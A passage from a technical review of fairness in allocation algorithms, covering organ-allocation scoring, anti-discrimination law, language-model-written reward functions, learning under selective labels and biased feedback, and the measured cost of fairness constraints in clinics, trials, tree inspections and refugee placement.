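| Patient access (children, past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The change is only five points out of a hundred, but it raises the weight of placement efficiency from 40 to 64 per cent of the weight of waiting-list survival, and it can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one candidate earns 10 biology points and 2 placement points, another earns 4 biology points and 6.5 placement points, and they are otherwise equal. Before the change, the first candidate leads by 12 points to 10.5. If both keep the same fraction of the available points in each category, the second now leads by about 13.5 to 12.4. In practice the fractions may change too, because the network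 also replaced its two distance scales with a single one.

HRSA expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, but does not expect out-of-order allocation to end. Its summary sets no target for any of these, so the public cannot tell whether a 15 per cent weight is higher than the aim requires. Poor compliance is a serious problem for any score, because simulated group shares are of little use if hospitals do not follow the ranking.

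Patient groups opposed the change. In a letter with 17 other organisations, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote that the network's lung committee had opposed it unanimously. The foundation also cited modelling shown to the committee in which the new weights raised waiting-list mortality, especially for patients who are hard to match, and argued that out-of-order allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. The network nevertheless put the change into effect in May 2026, and HRSA was still publishing public comments on it in June.

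*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* also describes work on kidneys, pancreases, hearts and livers. OPTN was still collecting comments on the pancreas design in February 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, studies the related problem of how regions can merge their waiting lists without leaving any region worse off than it was alone. Each region's previous outcome becomes its minimum target. Merging reduces waste, because an organ with no suitable local recipient can go to another region. But a policy that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with many donors that those regions lose by joining.

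Okada shows that, in a simplified queueing model, mixtures of fixed priority rankings can produce every achievable outcome, much as they did for the constrained bandits. The paper's algorithm finds an approximately optimal mixture that keeps any region's shortfall as small as the designer likes. The model assumes that compatibility works the same way for all patients, so it leaves out the hard-to-match patients at the centre of the lung dispute.

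### Scoring the group or a stand-in for it

The lung score has no term for sex, but some of its biology points probably help women. Shorter candidates have fewer suitable donors, and women are shorter on average. Pregnancy can also produce antibodies that rule out many donors. The kidney method similarly works towards group targets without giving points for race. The alternative is to score group membership directly.

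The US liver score does this for sex. MELD 3.0, which the network adopted in 2023, estimates how urgently a patient needs a transplant and adds 1.33 points for women. The older score relied heavily on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which can make their kidney disease look milder than it is. At an albumin level of 3.5 g/dL, the extra points raise the score as much as a creatinine reading about 13 per cent higher would.

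The 1.33 points added for women come from a model of who dies while waiting, not from a target for women's share of livers. They correct a prediction, whereas a multiplier reflects how much a programme is willing to give up to reach a target. A designer should keep the two separate. If the prediction already includes the correction, the weight only has to close whatever gap to the target remains, and there may be none.

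US law makes direct scoring by race very difficult. Courts let a public body classify people by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classification by sex must be substantially related to an important interest, which is easier to show when the sexes have a measured medical difference. Federal statutes also forbid discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money.

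Stand-ins carry legal risk too. In July 2025 the US Justice Department issued guidance telling recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria, such as geographic targeting, are unlawful if an organisation chooses them to favour people by race or sex. The guidance does not bind courts, but a linear programme with a constraint on racial shares would leave a written record of such a purpose, even if race never entered the score. In December 2025 the department also repealed its own rules against neutral practices that merely have unequal effects by race, so a designer's intention now matters more to it than the resulting shares.

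EU law focuses more on effects. The Race Equality Directive covers healthcare and forbids neutral criteria that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It also lets member states adopt measures to compensate for ethnic disadvantage. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, but not on sex. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps with auditing a score but doesn't by itself authorise extra points for an ethnic group.

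The main argument for a direct term is precision. In the dialysis example, a designer who wanted an average gap of 2 points between the groups would have to give 6.7 points for long dialysis. Forty patients in group 1 would receive those points, and 30 in group 2 would not. A direct term gives 2 points to everyone in group 2 and nobody else. A direct term is also easy to find in a published formula and to challenge.

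Defenders of stand-ins can answer that long dialysis is a hardship for anyone, so the 40 patients in group 1 also have a claim to the points. A direct term gives the same bonus to well-off and badly-off members of a group, and it depends on how people report their membership. These are good reasons to score hardship, but they justify only as many points as the hardship deserves. They don't justify raising the dialysis weight from 0.61 to 6.7 solely to reach a group target.

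### Rewards written by language models

Health workers may not want to choose weights or write linear programmes. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that let health workers type a request such as "Prioritize agents with low income". A language model then writes the reward function as code, and a restless-bandit program uses it to allocate resources.

The study simulated a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Each week for 12 weeks, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 women to encourage them to listen. The researchers took the women's listening patterns from real data but generated the effects of the calls artificially. For each request, Google's Gemini Pro wrote 20 candidate rewards over five rounds.

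In the baseline system, the language model also chose the final reward. Verma and colleagues instead simulated each candidate, scored it on every part of the request, and let a welfare function such as the sum or the minimum of the scores pick the winner. The table compares the baseline with the version that maximises the sum. Changes are relative to the policy without any priorities, and the last column measures how far benefits shifted between levels of features that the request did not mention:

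| Who picks the reward | Extra instruction | Change for favoured groups | Change in total benefit | Shift in other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | +6.8% | −6.2% | 0.30 |
| Language model | Avoid shifts | −0.3% | Not reported | 0.28 |
| Language model | Maximise the total | +3.4% | −5.7% | Not reported |
| Simulation scores | None | +13.1% | −5.4% | 0.32 |
| Simulation scores | Avoid shifts | +15.4% | Not reported | 0.10 |
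| Simulation scores | Maximise the total | +8.9% | −3.9% | Not reported |

Asking the language model to protect other groups did little for them and eliminated the favoured groups' gain. Scoring the same aim in simulation cut the shift by about two thirds. The favoured groups' gain rose slightly, but by less than two standard errors, so the rise may be due to chance.

Other groups can lose even when no one asks for this. In one example, prioritising women with low incomes reduced the benefits of highly educated women, because income and education are correlated. Even favoured groups can lose when a request names two of them. The group that did worse of the two ended up 5.3 per cent below its original benefit on average when the language model chose the reward, but gained about 2 per cent when the reward was chosen using simulation scores.

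Some of the code was wrong. In one printed example, the prompt requests priority for young mothers, but the resulting reward depends on a feature that the prompt lists as having completed sixth to ninth grade. That reward also gives no value to anyone without the feature, so the program would call other women only to use up spare calls. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but their code would still have to set how much to take from one group to give to another, because "prioritize" does not specify an amount.

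If every score is within a factor α of the truth, the selection step is guaranteed to choose a reward that achieves at least α² of the best welfare among the candidates. With α = 0.9, that is 81 per cent. The guarantee does not help if all 20 candidates are poor.

A health worker could supply the missing number by stating a target, such as a 10 per cent increase in listening among women with low incomes. The language model would then only need to identify the group in the data, and the program could search for the weight. Because this program ranks women by the Whittle index, which is not always optimal, the group's benefit may not always rise with the weight. Simulating a range of weights before relying on bisection would be safer.

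## Allocating while learning: priors, exploration and unseen outcomes

To calculate a weight from a target, a clinic needs infection probabilities, which it has to estimate. If its estimates are too low for one group, its policy can be exactly optimal under those estimates and still test people in the wrong order.

### A weight that undoes a wrong prior

A Bayesian policy has the highest value on average over the possibilities in its prior, but other designs can produce more successes at particular true success rates. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports such scenarios in its comparisons and lists as a myth the belief that a Bayesian policy always produces the most successes.

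Suppose patient A in group 1 has a 0.25 chance of infection. The clinic's prior gives patient B in group 2 a 0.20 chance, but the true rate for people like B is 0.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted cases are:

| Order of testing | By the clinic's prior | By the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.430 | 0.520 |
| B first | 0.425 | 0.525 |

Without a weight, the clinic wrongly starts with A. A weight of 1.5 on group 2 raises B's value from 0.20 to 0.30, so the clinic starts with B. By its own estimates, the clinic gives up 0.005 cases for fairness, but it actually finds 0.005 more. With the right prior, it would have started with B without any weight.

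A weight and a better prior have different effects once results arrive. Suppose the prior for group 2 is a Beta distribution with parameters (2, 8), which has a mean of 0.20 and counts for as much as ten tests. If the true rate is 0.30, the estimate rises as the clinic tests more people:

| Tests in group 2 | Expected estimate | Weight needed to correct it | Real priority if the weight stays at 1.5 |
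|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| 90 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 1.45 |

The weight began as a correction and ends up as a preference of nearly 1.5 to 1 that nobody chose.

### Telling a correction from a priority

Designers can often distinguish the two by checking calibration by group. Among people to whom the clinic gave a 0.20 chance of infection, about 20 per cent should test positive in each group. If 400 such people in group 2 take a test and 120 are positive, the excess over the expected 80 is five standard deviations, so the estimate is too low and the clinic should correct it directly. With only 20 tests, 6 positives instead of the expected 4 could easily be due to chance. If the estimates are calibrated and the department still wants a weight, the weight expresses a priority.

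Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among the six kinds of uncertainty they list in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*. Measurement uncertainty concerns how well the data capture what the decision-maker wants to measure. "Desired state" uncertainty concerns which existing inequalities the decision-maker should correct, a question that more data alone cannot settle.

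Some economists conclude that a planner should train predictions purely for accuracy and consider equity only when making decisions. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) reports this argument but notes that the two stages are hard to separate when decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

A calibration check can also miss an error in how the outcome is measured. If the test kit fails to detect a third of infections in group 2, a true rate of 0.30 appears in the records as 0.20. The clinic's estimate of 0.20 then looks perfectly calibrated, and a weight of 1.5 on group 2 looks like a decision to give the group priority, when it actually corrects the estimate back to 0.30. Only outside evidence, such as a more accurate test, can reveal the error.

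*Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) proves a related limit for a fairness rule that compares a person's expected outcome with what it would have been if a protected attribute had been different. If the observed results carry no information about some part of that comparison, no policy can guarantee that its average loss of reward and its average fairness violation both shrink to zero.

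### Missed cases among people nobody tested

A clinic has no results for the people it did not test, a problem known as *selective labels*. It can therefore enforce a constraint on the share of cases found only as accurately as it can estimate infections among the untested.

Leaving untested people out of the calculation doesn't work. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, because all of them were accepted. Similarly, everyone whose infection appears in the clinic's test records has been tested.

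The clinic can instead use a model to predict who among the untested is infected. For each group, the analysis by Valdrighi and colleagues then gives

$$\text{measured share found}=\text{true share found}\times\left(1-\frac{r\,\epsilon}{\tilde\phi}\right)$$

where *r* is the fraction of the group that goes untested, ε is the predicted minus the actual infection rate among those people, and φ̃ is the fraction of the group that the clinic counts as infected, from tests and predictions together.

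Suppose, as before, that the clinic with 550 kits believes group 2 has 60 cases when it really has 80. The equal-share plan tests 250 of the group's 1,000 members, and the model predicts 30 cases among the other 750 when there are 50. Then *r* is 0.75, ε is about −0.027 and φ̃ is 0.06, so the measured share is a third higher than the true one. An algorithm designed to close the measured gap may also learn to exploit such errors, reducing the measured gap without reducing the true one.

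Valdrighi and colleagues therefore divide the permitted gap between the measured gap and the possible prediction bias. For some fairness measures, a limit of 0.05 means that each must stay below 0.025. For equal opportunity, both limits become stricter as the prediction error grows. They estimate the error among rejected people using data on accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This works only if everyone who might be rejected now had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy.

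Their algorithm, SELLF, adds penalties to a standard learning method. One applies when the measured gap is too large, and another when the policy separates accepted from rejected people so sharply that the error estimate becomes unreliable. They tested it in three simulations that combined real data with assumed dynamics. In the lending simulation, a credit score from 1 to 10 rises after a repaid loan, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal. The gap below is the difference between groups in approval rates among people who would repay:

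| Method | True gap | Lender's funds, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three constrained methods that measure only accepted applicants | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Constrained method that sees every true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with outright refusal of the weakest applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The three ordinary constrained methods behaved much like the unconstrained method, as the zero-gap result predicts. SELLF met the limit of 0.05 but reduced the lender's gain by about 61 per cent, from 625 to 246. It beat the method with full information partly because it approved more risky applicants.

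SELLF did not always meet the limit. In a simulation of a preparatory course for Brazil's school-leaving exam, it reduced the gap in pass rates from 0.15 to 0.12, and the method that saw every outcome also reduced it only to 0.12. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that decisions had less influence in this simulation because pass rates depended heavily on where students started.

### Averaging unfairness over the belief state

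Even an unbiased estimate of unseen cases can be misleading if its uncertainty is ignored. Suppose a clinic can test everyone in either the north or the south of a city. It considers it equally likely that the north has 80 per cent of group 1's cases and 20 per cent of group 2's, or the reverse. On average, half of each group's cases are in the north, so a designer who uses only that average will conclude that testing the north finds 50 per cent of cases in both groups. But whichever possibility is true, it will find 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other.

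Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, avoid this by calculating the unfairness under each possibility and then averaging. If *b* is the current belief over models θ, the policy π maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[u_\theta(\pi)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}[f_\theta(\pi)]$$

where *u* is the usefulness of the decisions, *f* is their unfairness and λ sets the trade-off. With the gap in shares found as the measure of unfairness, testing only the north scores 0.6. Testing a random half of the people in each area scores zero, because it finds an expected 50 per cent of each group's cases under both possibilities.

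Averaging over the possible models avoids requiring exact fairness under every one of them, which can be too strict. A rule that ignores all information about people always meets that requirement, but it may be the only rule that does, even when each model alone would allow a better one.

Averaging matters less once the belief is accurate. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that if the belief puts probability at least 1 − δ on models within ε of the truth, a policy that is fair by either calculation is also nearly fair in reality. With two groups, two outcomes and two actions, the extra unfairness, summed over all eight combinations, is at most 16(ε + δ). This bound is 0.32 even when ε and δ are both 0.01, so the guarantee is loose.

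Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested both calculations on the COMPAS data, a set of US criminal records, using 6,000 people for learning and 1,214 for evaluation. The two performed equally well when fairness had no weight, but averaging did better when fairness had some weight. When outcomes were available only for people the system released, averaging did better even with no weight on fairness. The researchers suggest that this is because averaging accounts for uncertainty. Their policies plan only one step ahead, because finding the best long-run policy would take too much computation.

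### Hard cut-offs and randomised decisions

A decision-maker who never accepts people below a cut-off never learns whether the cut-off is right. Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that needs 70 per cent of its loans to be repaid. The bank starts by lending only to applicants above some credit score, fits a model to 10,000 sampled applicants and then uses the model to decide who gets a loan. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless. More applicants would not have helped, since every observed repayment came from above the cut-off.

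They also prove that the error can persist through repeated updates. Many learning algorithms revise a rule only when it makes mistakes on the available data. If the initial cut-off is too strict and everyone above it repays, such an algorithm leaves the cut-off unchanged.

The remedy is to give every kind of person some chance of acceptance. To correct for the uneven chances, the analyst counts each accepted person who had a one-in-ten chance as ten people. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from such a policy are enough, in principle, to find the best policy. The selection need not be random, so a clinic could test every twentieth person whom it would otherwise turn away.

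In the clinic with 550 kits, the plan that finds the most cases tests none of the 875 low-risk members of group 2, whose estimated infection rate is 4 per cent. Suppose the clinic diverts 50 kits from high-risk people to a random sample of these low-risk members. If the estimate is right, the clinic should expect to find 8 fewer cases. If the true rate is 12 per cent, the sample has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least five positives, compared with 5 per cent if the estimate is right. The clinic would then discover that its original plan finds only about 19 per cent of group 2's cases, not 42 per cent, which an audit of its ordinary testing records could not have shown because the plan tests none of these low-risk members.

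An optimal Bayesian policy also explores, without needing to randomise, but only as far as its prior and discount factor justify. Suppose a van makes one test a day. At group 1's site, each test finds a case with a known probability of 0.25. At group 2's site, the probability is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy never visits group 2's site, because the expected gain from the information is smaller than the expected initial loss. There is therefore a 50% chance that the policy neglects the better site forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the optimal policy tries group 2's site. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* notes that the Gittins rule can leave learning incomplete only when there is discounting.

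Kilbertus and colleagues tested exploring policies on the COMPAS data over 200 rounds. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the exploring policies had produced more total benefit, even after subtracting the losses from exploring. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between groups, even without a fairness constraint.

Lee and colleagues simulated a lender that updates its model every quarter for ten quarters. In the first quarter, the lender knows every applicant's outcome. After that, most of the methods tested reserve part of the budget for uncertain applicants, chosen at random, by predicted repayment, or because their confidence intervals cross the approval threshold. Another method learns from an estimate of what refused loans would have produced. When the records understated repayment in the minority group, this method produced much smaller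 gaps between groups and slightly more profit than the others, which performed similarly.

Some of the improvement in that result may come from optimistic predictions about refused applicants. For an applicant who would repay with probability *p*, where a repaid loan gains *g* and a default loses *l*, the paper defines the value of a refusal as (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is high when the applicant is likely to default. The printed training formula instead uses *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This rises with *p*, so training with it would raise the predicted repayment of refused applicants whatever the data showed.

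Randomising also has legal and ethical limits. Lee and colleagues warn that two similar applicants may receive different decisions, which could breach anti-discrimination law. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip, so one of their policies accepts everyone above the cut-off and randomises only below it. With a fixed number of kits, however, testing a low-risk person means that a high-risk person goes untested. A clinic should be able to say how many cases it expects to miss by exploring and what decision the results could change.

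Fairness rules can slow learning. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires options to have equal chances of selection until the data distinguish them. Over *T* rounds, this raises the unavoidable loss from the order of log *T* to log² *T*. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026), a rule that similar people be treated similarly has a larger effect. With five features per person, the loss grows as *T*^0.75, compared with about *T*^0.5 for learning the rewards alone. Neither rule concerns parity between groups, but both delay when a programme can act on what it has learned.

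### When the recorded result is biased

Exploration doesn't help if the results are biased against a group. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, consider a lender that sees a down payment now but sees repayment only years later. If down payments understate how reliable one group's borrowers are, an ordinary learning algorithm will favour the other group.

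Their algorithm assumes that the groups' true average rewards are equal. It estimates how far the recorded averages differ, treats the difference as bias and adjusts the affected group's estimates. It also chooses at random with probability 1/*t*^(1/3) in round *t*, which is 10 per cent in round 1,000. They prove that its total loss, measured by the true rewards, grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), so halving the average loss per round takes about eight times as many rounds.

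The algorithm sets its correction by assuming that the groups have equal averages. If recorded infection rates are 0.30 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 2, it would raise group 2's estimates by about 0.10. This is right if the kit misses infections in group 2, but if group 2 really has fewer infections, the clinic would be moving tests to people who need them less. The clinic can't tell which is true from its records, because they are identical in both cases. For the same reason, Schumann and colleagues could calculate the true loss only in artificial data, not in their two real datasets.

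A clinic can check the assumption by retesting group 2 members who tested negative, using a more accurate test. If 100 members of the group give 20 positive and 80 negative results, and the kit misses a third of the group's infections, then 10 of the negatives are wrong. Retesting 100 people with negative results would then find about 12 infections. If it finds none, the clinic has no reason to add the correction.

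### Experiments that also protect participants

In a clinical trial, the aim is to measure a treatment's effect precisely, which can conflict with the interests of the people in it. Wei, Ma and Wang, in *Fair Adaptive Experiments*, choose the fraction *e_j* of each group *j* that receives the treatment so as to minimise

$$\sum_j p_j\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2(1)}{e_j}+\frac{\sigma_j^2(0)}{1-e_j}\right)$$

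Here *p_j* is the group's share of participants, and σ_*j*(1) and σ_*j*(0) are the standard deviations of its outcomes with and without treatment. The sum determines how imprecise the estimated effect will be. Minimising it alone assigns more people to whichever option has more variable outcomes, even if that option harms them.

They add two main constraints. The treated fractions in any two groups may differ by at most a chosen amount, and at least half of a group must receive the treatment if it helps that group, or at most half if it harms it. The trial starts with an even split, and at every stage they re-estimate the effects and variances and solve the problem again.

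One of their simulations has two equal groups. Treatment lowers group 1's average outcome by 3 and raises group 2's by 2. The standard deviations with and without treatment are 2.5 and 1.5 in group 1, and 1.2 and 3.5 in group 2. The most precise design would treat 62.5 per cent of group 1, which treatment harms, and 26 per cent of group 2, which it helps. Under the constraints that protect participants, the best allowed design treats exactly half of each group and needs about 12 per cent more participants for the same precision.

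Wei and colleagues report more precise estimates than a fixed half-and-half split in this simulation. That advantage should fade as the trial grows, because their constraints lead to the same split in the long run. The method is more useful when treatment both helps a group and makes its outcomes more variable. If the standard deviation is 3 with treatment and 1 without it, treating 75 per cent of the group reduces this part of the variance by a fifth compared with an even split, and more people benefit.

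Wei and colleagues prove that the actual allocation fractions converge to the best allowed ones and that the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The proofs assume that results arrive without delay and that outcomes do not drift over time. The guarantees don't cover the first participants, who join before anyone knows which option is better. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) finds a similar limit when a trial is scored by the expected outcome of its worst-treated participant, because good treatment later cannot make up for the early uncertainty.

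### Updating weights at set reviews

The index theorem fails when weights change continuously, and it can also fail when the clinic learns continuously about a group. If the clinic doesn't know group 2's infection rate, each member's result changes the estimates for all the others, so the patients are no longer independent. When members look alike and nothing else links the groups, the clinic can treat the whole group as one arm, as with the van's two sites. Otherwise, it can fix the group's estimated rate and weight for a period, compute the index policy for those values, and revise the rate and weight at a review. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that organisations normally deploy a fixed model for a while before updating it anyway.

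The policy is then optimal within each period for a problem in which the current values are permanent, but not for the programme as a whole. The department should set the review dates in advance, because holding a review whenever group 2 falls behind would create a catch-up weight.

Changes made at frequent reviews would mostly reflect noise. With 40 tests a month and a true rate of 30 per cent, the monthly yield will usually fall between 16 and 44 per cent. If a department reset its weight each month to correct a prior of 20 per cent, chance alone could move the weight from 0.8 to 2.2. Pooling three months narrows the range of yields to about 22 to 38 per cent, and keeping all earlier results narrows it further.

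At each review, the clinic should first update the infection estimates, using both the random sample and the ordinary tests, and check their calibration by group. It can then decide whether the target still requires a weight. If the weight of 1.5 was only correcting the prior, the estimate of 0.28 after 40 tests will already include most of that correction, and keeping the weight would be a new decision to give group 2 priority. The clinic then has to recompute the whole policy, because changed probabilities alter the value of both testing people and reaching their contacts.

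## Measuring what fairness costs

A department that reviews its weight or parity rule also needs to know what the rule costs. The usual measure is the price of fairness, which is the share of the best achievable value that a fairness requirement gives up:

$$\text{price}=1-\frac{V(\text{best policy that meets the requirement})}{V(\text{best policy without it})}$$

In the clinic with 550 kits, the best plan finds 110 cases. Requiring equal shares of cases found lowers the total to 90, a loss of 18 per cent. Requiring equal testing rates lowers it to 86, a loss of 22 per cent. Requiring equal yield does not lower the total, because a plan that finds 110 cases already satisfies it. For a group weight, the 1/α bound gives the maximum loss in advance, which is 50 per cent for a weight of 2.

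The percentage loss from equal shares depends on whether the designer counts cases found or cases missed. The two groups have 180 cases between them. The best plan misses 70 and the equal-share plan misses 90, which is 29 per cent more. Studies that minimise delays or losses report this kind of percentage, which is not comparable with one based on cases found.

### Drawing the trade-off

One price describes one requirement. To give a department a choice, the designer can solve the problem for a range of targets and plot each group's outcome against the total:

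| Target for group 2 | Cases found, group 1 | Cases found, group 2 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85 | 25 | 110 | 0% |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 18% |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 36% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

Searching over a grid of weights would find only the first row of this table, because the other rows are not corners. Weights work better when risks vary smoothly within each group, because the best plan then changes slightly whenever the weights change.

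Each point on the plot needs an uncertainty range, partly because simulation results vary by chance. If the designer simulates the best plan and the equal-share plan on separate sets of patients, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 12.7 cases per run, while the expected difference is 20. Simulating both plans on the same patients reduces the standard deviation to about 5, because the plans have most tests in common. Using separate patients would take more than six times as many runs to reach the same precision.

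More runs do not correct errors in the assumed infection rates. If the true rate among group 2's low-risk members were 12 per cent instead of 4, the group would have 130 cases, and the best equal-share plan would find about 94 cases in total. That would be about 14 per cent fewer than the best unconstrained plan, not 18 per cent fewer. A designer should therefore recalculate the whole curve for several plausible sets of rates.

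### Comparing with the best policy, not the old one

New programmes often replace poor ones, which can make it look as if fairness requires no loss of efficiency. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) study how New York's parks department inspects reports of hazardous or damaged trees. They simulated new ways to divide inspectors among the city's boroughs and to rank types of report, using the actual reports and daily inspection counts from 2019. They measure efficiency by risk-weighted delay, counting an uninspected report as a delay of 100 days. They measure inequity by comparing the best-served and worst-served boroughs for each type of report.

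| Policy | Delay (old practice = 1) | Delay (most efficient policy = 1) | Inequity (old practice = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.825 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 1.01 | 0.447 |
| Most equitable | 0.902 | 1.13 | 0.426 |

Even the most equitable policy reduces delay by 10 per cent compared with the old practice, but it increases delay by 13 per cent compared with the most efficient policy. The second figure measures the efficiency lost to fairness, which a comparison with the old practice alone would miss. For the kidney rule that policymakers proposed, blaming fairness for the whole loss would have overstated its effect, because the rule gave up life years that its own fairness constraints did not require.

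The balanced policy is the most useful result in the table. It causes 1 per cent more delay than the most efficient policy but almost halves inequity. Liu and Garg explain that long delays in one borough also raise the city's total delay, so reducing the worst delays improves both equity and efficiency.

They then tested the policies chosen for 2019 on later years. In 2022, the policy chosen for equity had 9 per cent more delay than the one chosen for efficiency, but in 2021 it had almost 10 per cent less. The 13 per cent difference is therefore specific to 2019. All three policies still beat the old practice on both measures in every year tested.

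A simplified version of their model shows where the price comes from. Each borough first gets enough inspectors to keep up with new reports, and the city then divides its spare capacity. The response time that a borough can promise is inversely proportional to its share of the spare capacity. Suppose one borough has four reports a day and another has one, all equally risky, and the whole spare capacity would allow a promise of one day in a single borough:

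| Split of spare capacity | Promised days | Reports × days |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds / one third (most efficient) | 1.5 / 3 | 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 3 = 9 |
| Half / half (equal promises) | 2 / 2 | 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10 |

Equal promises cost 11 per cent more. In general, when the department eventually inspects every report, the price is

$$\sum_i \frac{(q_i^{\text{eff}}-q_i^{\text{eq}})^2}{q_i^{\text{eq}}}$$

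where *q_i* is the share of spare capacity that goes to each combination of borough and report type under the efficient and the equal plans. It is zero when the two plans coincide, as they do for identical boroughs. Doubling the spare capacity halves every promised time, so the absolute cost falls from 1 to 0.5 but the percentage stays at 11.

### Jobs for refugees

In *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) measured the loss from imposing fairness when a resettlement agency must send each new case to a town or region with limited room before it knows who will come next. They used 1,175 US cases and 1,543 Dutch cases from 2016, and a statistical model that predicts each case's chance of finding work in each location. They drew 50 resampled sequences of arrivals for each setting.

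Their simpler fair algorithm sends a case from group *g* to the location *j* with the highest value of

$$(1+\lambda_g)\,w_j-\mu_j$$

where *w_j* is the predicted chance of employment and μ_*j* is the price of using up a place there. The factor 1 + λ_*g* is a group weight, which the algorithm calculates from a minimum employment level for each group. This works poorly for very small groups, and one US group had a single case. A second algorithm therefore also reserves some places and occasionally gives a member of a struggling group the best location for that person.

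The table uses their most demanding rule, under which every group must reach the highest level that the worst-off group could attain. The figures are percentages of the employment that a planner could achieve with no fairness rule and advance knowledge of all arrivals:

| Method | Dutch cases by age | Dutch cases by education | US cases by country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, arrivals known in advance | 97 | 99 | 99 |
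| No fairness rule, arrivals unknown | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Group weights, arrivals unknown | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Group weights and reserved places, arrivals unknown | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Random assignment | 46 | 46 | 67 |

The 95 in the first column reflects a loss of five points, three of them due to fairness. The other two come from not knowing who will arrive, since the algorithm without a fairness rule also loses them. Under the two less demanding rules, which guarantee each group what it would get from random assignment or from its proportional share of places, the fair algorithms lost at most one point more than the algorithm without a fairness rule.

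In several settings, the ordinary algorithm left the worst-served group below half of its required level. Group weights raised this to at least 91 per cent in the Dutch settings, and adding reserved places raised it to at least 92 per cent in the US settings.

Fairness reduced expected employment only slightly because people in different groups often benefit from the same places by similar amounts. In Freund and colleagues' example, one person has a 0.70 chance of work in the better location and 0.40 in the other, while a second person has chances of 0.68 and 0.39. Giving the better location to the second person instead of the first lowers the expected number of jobs by only 0.01 but raises the second person's chance from 0.39 to 0.68. The loss would be larger if one group gained much more than the other from the better location. All these figures assume that the predictions are right. A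 model that underestimates one group's prospects would distort both that group's minimum level and the estimated loss from fairness.

### Building complaints in New York

The evidence from another New York department is weaker. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained algorithms to decide which complaints to the city's Department of Buildings need urgent attention. The reward combined speed, cost and keeping homes habitable with a penalty for treating richer and poorer areas unequally. They report that one algorithm came close to parity across income groups while handling 4 to 7 per cent fewer complaints, but they give no table or interval for this result.

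For elevator complaints, the department's existing rule scored better than both of the main learning algorithms. It was therefore the best policy without a fairness term, and the correct baseline for measuring how much performance is lost by adding one.

The definition of parity also has a problem. Residents of some areas report problems less often, so Aldridge and colleagues want to compare urgent responses with the estimated number of incidents instead of the number of complaints. They estimate incidents by dividing an area's complaints by a reporting rate, which they calculate as one minus the fraction of complaints that are duplicates. If two areas each make 100 complaints, with 50 duplicates in the first and 10 in the second, the formula gives 200 incidents for the first and 111 for the second. But frequent duplicates suggest that residents report readily, so the first area probably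 has fewer unreported incidents. The correction therefore shifts attention towards areas that already report more. The study recommends the correction but also lists it as future work, so it is unclear whether the 4 to 7 per cent figure depends on it.

### Learning many trade-offs at once

Training a separate policy for every weight can take a long time. Cimpean and colleagues instead train one neural network to produce many policies. The network takes as input the current situation and a target for each objective, such as a performance level and a maximum gap between groups, and outputs actions intended to reach those targets.

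They tested this in two simulations, with 10 training runs of 500,000 steps each. In the first, an employer builds a team of 100 from applicants who resemble the Belgian population. In the second, a bank checks up to 1,000 card transactions from two continents, about 10 per cent of them fraudulent. They also trained an algorithm on performance alone to estimate the best achievable score, which is the right kind of baseline.

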